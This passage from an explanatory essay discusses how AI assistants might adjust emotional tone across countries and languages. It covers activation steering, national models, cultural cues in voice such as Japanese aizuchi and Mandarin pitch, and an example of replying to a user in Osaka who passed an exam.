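The approach has several likely problems. Too large an α can make a model repetitive or incoherent. Reducing enthusiasm might produce gloom instead of serenity, since many feelings are low in enthusiasm. The change could affect the assistant's recommendations as well as its tone. Anthropic derived its vectors from stories about characters with various emotions, but a user might want an assistant that sounds calm without sounding like a calm character. A company would have to check each setting with readers of each language,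 because the same α may not sound equally strong in English and Korean.

### Models built for one country

The deepest change would be to build a separate model, with local text, raters and product managers. OpenAI argues in its localization statement that only a few countries can develop leading models themselves, and offers to adapt its own for the others. It has a commercial interest in that view. A government or company can also adapt a model whose weights are free to download.

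A model's country of origin has so far been a poor predictor of its tone, even for models made in Russia. One possible reason is that developers everywhere use similar methods, and sometimes use text or judgements from the same leading models.

A national model also has a default, which can be just as unsuitable for many of its users. For example, it might choose Japanese honorifics more reliably but still fail to identify which Japanese users want to celebrate loudly.

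### Register in speech

In a voice assistant, pitch, pace and loudness can make the same words, such as "You passed", sound excited or calm. In June 2025, OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's voice for paying users, making its pauses and emphasis more natural and improving how it expressed empathy and sarcasm. The upgrade was the same in all markets, and OpenAI warned of occasional unexpected changes in tone and pitch. Its October 2025 Model Spec lets the assistant vary its vocal tone and pace within a normal human range, which leaves plenty of room for local adaptation.

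But the same vocal cue can mean different things in different languages. In Mandarin, a change of pitch can change a word's meaning, so software trained on English might classify an ordinary sentence as excited. Su, Watanabe and Lee describe this error and others in *Enabling Internationalization of Affective Speech Technology using LLMs*. A system may mistake reserved speech for indifference or honorific speech for joy. It may also mistake *aizuchi*, the short responses Japanese listeners use to show they are following, for agreement or pleasure. An assistant that makes these mistakes will choose the wrong register for its reply.

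Four of the five large collections of emotional speech that the paper lists are in English, and the fifth is in Taiwanese Mandarin. Speech models now also generate training data and judge other models' output. If their voices are too excited for some listeners, they could pass that manner on to later systems and then rate it as correct. This is plausible, but the paper is a survey and position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often any of these errors occur.

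Su and colleagues also rely on Tsai's earlier finding that Americans value calm less than East Asians do, but the 2025 meta-analysis didn't support it. A developer who gave every East Asian voice a slow, level delivery on that basis could easily be wrong. Su and colleagues propose the better approach of changing one feature at a time, such as pitch range or speaking rate, and asking local listeners what they hear.

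### An exam result in Osaka

Suppose a user in Osaka writes in English, "I passed the exam I had failed twice." She has changed no settings. Three of these methods could lead to three different replies:

| What the assistant relies on | Method | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Her location | An instruction to be polite and restrained with users in Japan | "Congratulations on passing the examination. Your hard work has paid off." |
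| Her language | A reward model trained on English speakers who mostly chose excited replies | "YES!!! You did it! 🎉 That is absolutely amazing!" |
| Her own manner | Mirroring a short, plain sentence | "I'm so glad. After two disappointments that must be a real relief." |

Each could be wrong. She might be an Australian teacher who finds the polite reply chilly, or a Japanese nurse practising her English who finds the excited one overwhelming. Her plain sentence might reflect relief, exhaustion or limited English. Even if she grew up in Osaka, an instruction for Japan as a whole might not suit her, since Osakans have a reputation for being livelier and more direct than people in Tokyo.

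Her own words are the best evidence of the three because they are about her and this occasion. If she had set enthusiasm to More, that choice should usually count for more than a guess based on one sentence. Without that setting, a calm, warm reply is a reasonable start. The assistant can become livelier if she writes back, "I screamed in the middle of the station!!!", and it won't have sounded too excited if she answers, "Thank you. I am very tired."
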